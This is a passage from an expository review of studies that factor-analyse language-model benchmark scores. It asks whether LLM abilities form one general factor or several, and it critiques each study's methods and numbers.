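The 29 models in the 2023 study also come in families, and scores on the language-modelling factor differ between them. All four models from AI21 score higher on this factor than any of the eight from Cohere. AI21's smallest model, with about 7 billion parameters, scores 0.36, while Cohere's highest-scoring model, with 52 billion, scores 0.09. Burnell and colleagues did not control for the developer, so the factor may partly reflect how each company trained its models, such as its choice of training text.

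## One general ability or several: what later studies found

Since 2023, researchers have reported between one and eight factors. These results conflict less than they seem to, because correlated abilities may share a more general factor, and the three abilities in the 2023 study are correlated.

### A general factor above the three

Burnell and colleagues report correlations of 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, and 0.22 between language modelling and reasoning. If one general factor produces all three correlations, the squared loading of comprehension must be 0.43 × 0.51 ÷ 0.22, or 0.997, so its loading is about 1.00. The loadings of language modelling and reasoning are then 0.43 and 0.51.

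Comprehension would then be almost the same as the general factor, while language modelling and reasoning would share only about 19% and 26% of their variance with it. One could therefore describe the 2023 result as one general ability and two narrower ones that are mostly independent of it.

This calculation is not in the paper, and with 29 models it is very uncertain. The correlation of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.53. If the true value were 0.30, comprehension's loading would be 0.86. If it were 0.15, the loading would have to exceed 1, so no single factor could produce the three correlations. The exact fit is not evidence for a general factor, because three free loadings can usually reproduce three positive correlations.

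The number of abilities a study reports can also depend on its method. If p tasks have an average correlation of r, the first principal component accounts for at least (1 + (p − 1)r) ÷ p of the variance. For the 27 HELM tasks, with an average correlation of 0.56, that minimum is 58%. Researchers using principal component analysis on the same scores could therefore have reported one dominant dimension.

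### Studies that found one dominant factor

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in a much larger sample. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face and cut the list to 591, mostly by removing near-duplicates. All the correlations among their 12 tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with an average of about 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people.

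The study's hypothesized model had four abilities beneath a general one: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. It failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. A single-factor model also fitted poorly, with a TLI of 0.814. Only a bifactor model fitted acceptably. In that model, every test loads on a general factor, and some tests also load on a narrower factor that is uncorrelated with it. The narrower factor covered knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples.

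Ilić and Gignac arrived at this model after seeing the data, and they had to let three pairs of tests correlate for reasons outside both factors. The battery is also narrow. Nine of the 12 tests consist of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, so their scores may correlate partly because they share a format. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that similar tests may have inflated the general factor. Model size accounted for about a quarter of the variance in that factor, so Kearns's objection about size partly applies here too.

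Other researchers found similar patterns with different models and tests. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) ran PCA on the scores of 77 base models. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The researchers interpreted these three as general, reasoning and programming capability, so their analysis can support a description of the models in terms of either one ability or three.

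*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* factor-analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks in current use. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. This is stronger evidence for a single general ability than the 2023 study provided, because the sample is five times as large and the analysis needed no narrower factor.

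A dominant factor partly justifies ranking models on a single scale, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Capabilities Index. In the data from Ilić and Gignac, the general factor accounts for about 94% of the variance in a total score on the 12 tests. But a total can hide differences that matter to a user. Maimon and colleagues find that two models with almost equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, have clearly different strengths on narrower factors.

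### Intelligence or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they are not sure that it measures intelligence. Gignac had earlier defined artificial intelligence as a system's capacity to complete novel tasks. Questions about law, medicine or history are not very novel to a model trained on much of what people have written about those subjects. The factor might therefore measure achievement, or how much a model has learned, rather than how well it handles something new.

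On the other hand, developers know that they should not train models on the benchmark questions, so a good score should require some generalisation. Ilić and Gignac think this may partly meet a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, in which a computer takes a new battery of intelligence tests without receiving extra data or algorithms for them. But they also note that models often fail to generalise and make mistakes that most people would avoid, and they leave the question open.

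More correlations among the same kinds of tests would not show whether models have a general ability to solve problems. A model with broader training could improve on tests of law, medicine and history either because it had gained such an ability or because it had more knowledge. Tests unlike anything in the training data would be more informative.

The neuropsychological study adapted three tests of human cognition for ten language models, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The average score on the three tests correlated 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks, which suggests that the general factor extends beyond exam-style questions.

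Yet scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average. They correlated 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual puzzles, though only six models had scores on both. Ten models are too few to show that visual reasoning is a separate ability.

### Eight factors from 44 tasks

Maimon and colleagues tested 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors. These include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

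Their rule for choosing how many factors to keep favours a large number. They kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1 and required the factors together to explain 85% of the variance. The first condition is weak for a table of 60 models and 44 tasks. If the scores were unrelated, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would still exceed 1 by chance. Fewer would do so when real factors explain some of the variance, so the eight factors are not necessarily all spurious, but parallel analysis would have been a stricter test. The second condition adds factors until they reach 85%, even if the last few reflect little that the tasks have in common.

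Maimon and colleagues also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated. This does not change how many factors pass the eigenvalue rule, but it makes the result look more like eight separate abilities. With no correlations between the factors, an analyst cannot extract a general factor from them, so whatever all the tasks share is divided among the eight.

Some of the eight dimensions are much better defined than others. Nine tasks load 0.78 or higher on general language understanding, while the highest loading on social and ethical judgment is 0.38. The structure remained stable when the team left out 30% of the models or any single task. These checks show that an analysis set to extract eight dimensions produces the same eight each time. The team does not claim that eight is the only correct number.

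The groups also differ from those of 2023. HellaSwag and the summarisation task XSUM both belonged to comprehension in the earlier study, but here they load on different factors. The reasoning factor breaks up more completely:

| Task | Loading on reasoning, 2023 | Main factor in the later study | Loading there |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 1.01 | Entailment and bias | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.96 | Specialised knowledge | 0.46 |
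| MATH | 0.86 | Precision and fidelity | 0.49 |
| CivilComments | 0.83 | Social and ethical judgment | 0.38 |

We would expect this if two unusually strong davinci models had made scores on these tasks correlate in 2023. The comparison can't prove that they did, because the later study used other models and prompts and extracted more factors, and extracting more factors tends to split groups of tasks. Still, the comparison counts against treating the 2023 reasoning factor as a fixed property of language models.

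The same study provides a test of Burnell and colleagues' proposal to shorten benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues left each of 20 models out of the analysis in turn and used its scores on 12 tasks to estimate its results on all 44. The average squared error was 0.095. Because the scores are standardised, this is roughly a tenth of the typical variance between models. The estimate was poor for only one model, bloomz-1b7.

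About a quarter of the tasks could therefore replace the full set for many purposes. This supports the 2023 proposal but is weaker evidence that there are eight abilities, because a strong general factor would also let a few tasks predict the rest. A shortened benchmark would miss any new skill that the 12 tasks do not require.

### Comparing the structures directly

Most of these studies estimated one kind of structure. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds in *AI Cartography*, fitting each to the answers of more than 4,000 models to questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks. They measured how well each structure reproduced the correlations (RMSEA, where lower is better) and how well it predicted held-out answers (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

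| Structure | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six factors beneath a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor plus six unrelated specific factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The bifactor model did best overall. A model with six uncorrelated factors predicted answers equally well but did not account for the correlations between benchmarks. The two models in the table with freely correlated factors reproduced those correlations well but predicted answers much less accurately, which suggests that they overfit the sample. A model with only one general factor came fairly close to the best results on both measures.

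So the leaderboard data favour a general factor plus a factor specific to each benchmark. The specific factors may not be abilities, since they could equally reflect a benchmark's format or subject. Hardy and colleagues did not test factors that span several benchmarks, as the 2023 study's factors do. They also found that answers to some questions were related in ways that none of the six structures explained, so none is a complete account. Many of the 4,000 models are variants of a few base models, and this comparison does not correct for that.

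They also found that the relationship between model size and the general factor was very consistent across groups of models, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.53 for the relationship between size and raw benchmark scores. This suggests that the general factor captures much of what models gain from growing larger, while the specific factors capture differences that size explains less consistently.

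### Whether the general factor is weakening

All these analyses pool models from different dates. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by period and ran a separate PCA on each group, using the same four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the programming test HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Variance on first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
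| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models improved fairly evenly while developers were mainly making them larger, and that the models then began to specialise.

The evidence for this is thin. The fall from 92% to 64% comes from comparing eight models with four, and Krakauer says the last group is too small to confirm a second factor. The fall may also have a simpler cause. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores hardly differ, so small chance differences weaken its correlations with other tests.

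When Krakauer added the models one by one in order of release, the first component's share of the variance never fell below 90%. But pooling models from different dates can inflate this share, because newer models tend to be better at everything, which alone makes all the benchmarks correlate. Krakauer therefore took a slightly larger set of five benchmarks and 19 models and subtracted from each score the value that a straight-line trend predicted for the model's release date. The first component's share dropped from 90% to 77%. Progress over time explains part of the general factor, but models released at about the same time still tend to be good or bad at all five benchmarks.

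Krakauer also reports that, after removing the first component, the benchmarks mostly correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24, and interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the average would be close to −0.25 whether or not models specialise. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights on the first component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero, and five sets of numbers that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25.

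### Methods that look at individual questions

Two recent methods examine single questions, which makes their results less dependent on the researchers' choice of models and benchmarks.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *BenchMIRT* in September 2026. It uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing, to estimate how difficult each question is and how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Because BenchMIRT allows for several abilities at once, it can also estimate which ability a question depends on. Ai2 applied it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks.

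The analysis produced two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, and produced them again when Ai2 repeated it. There were two partly because Ai2 had selected six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. More usefully, the analysis showed that some benchmarks did not match their labels. BBQ, usually counted as a safety test, followed reasoning much more closely than safety. It had also loaded highly on the reasoning factor in 2023, when the method and most of the other tasks were different.

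WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge and gives higher scores to models that fail to provide it. Ai2 found that better reasoners scored lower on it, so a model could appear safer by being less capable. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Scores on most of its questions tracked safety, but scores on those asking for copyrighted text did so much less. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which audited HarmBench using HELM's safety results, likewise found that a single dimension did not adequately explain the answers, though its analysis could not identify what the further dimensions represent.

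BenchMIRT still infers its dimensions from differences between models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, start from the questions instead. Their team includes Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the 2023 study. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of capabilities such as reasoning and domain knowledge (see Microsoft's account of the project, *ADeLe*). An automated procedure applies the rubrics to produce a profile of each benchmark's demands. The researchers then build a profile of a model's abilities from how its success changes as the demands rise.

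Zhou and colleagues report that these profiles show what common benchmarks really measure and robustly predict how models will do on new questions. Burnell and colleagues had hoped to do this with their three factors. Unlike factor loadings, the ratings also stay the same when someone adds or removes a model. But the researchers chose the 18 scales in advance, so the number of scales does not show how many abilities language models have. Models' positions on those scales could still correlate strongly enough to produce a general factor.
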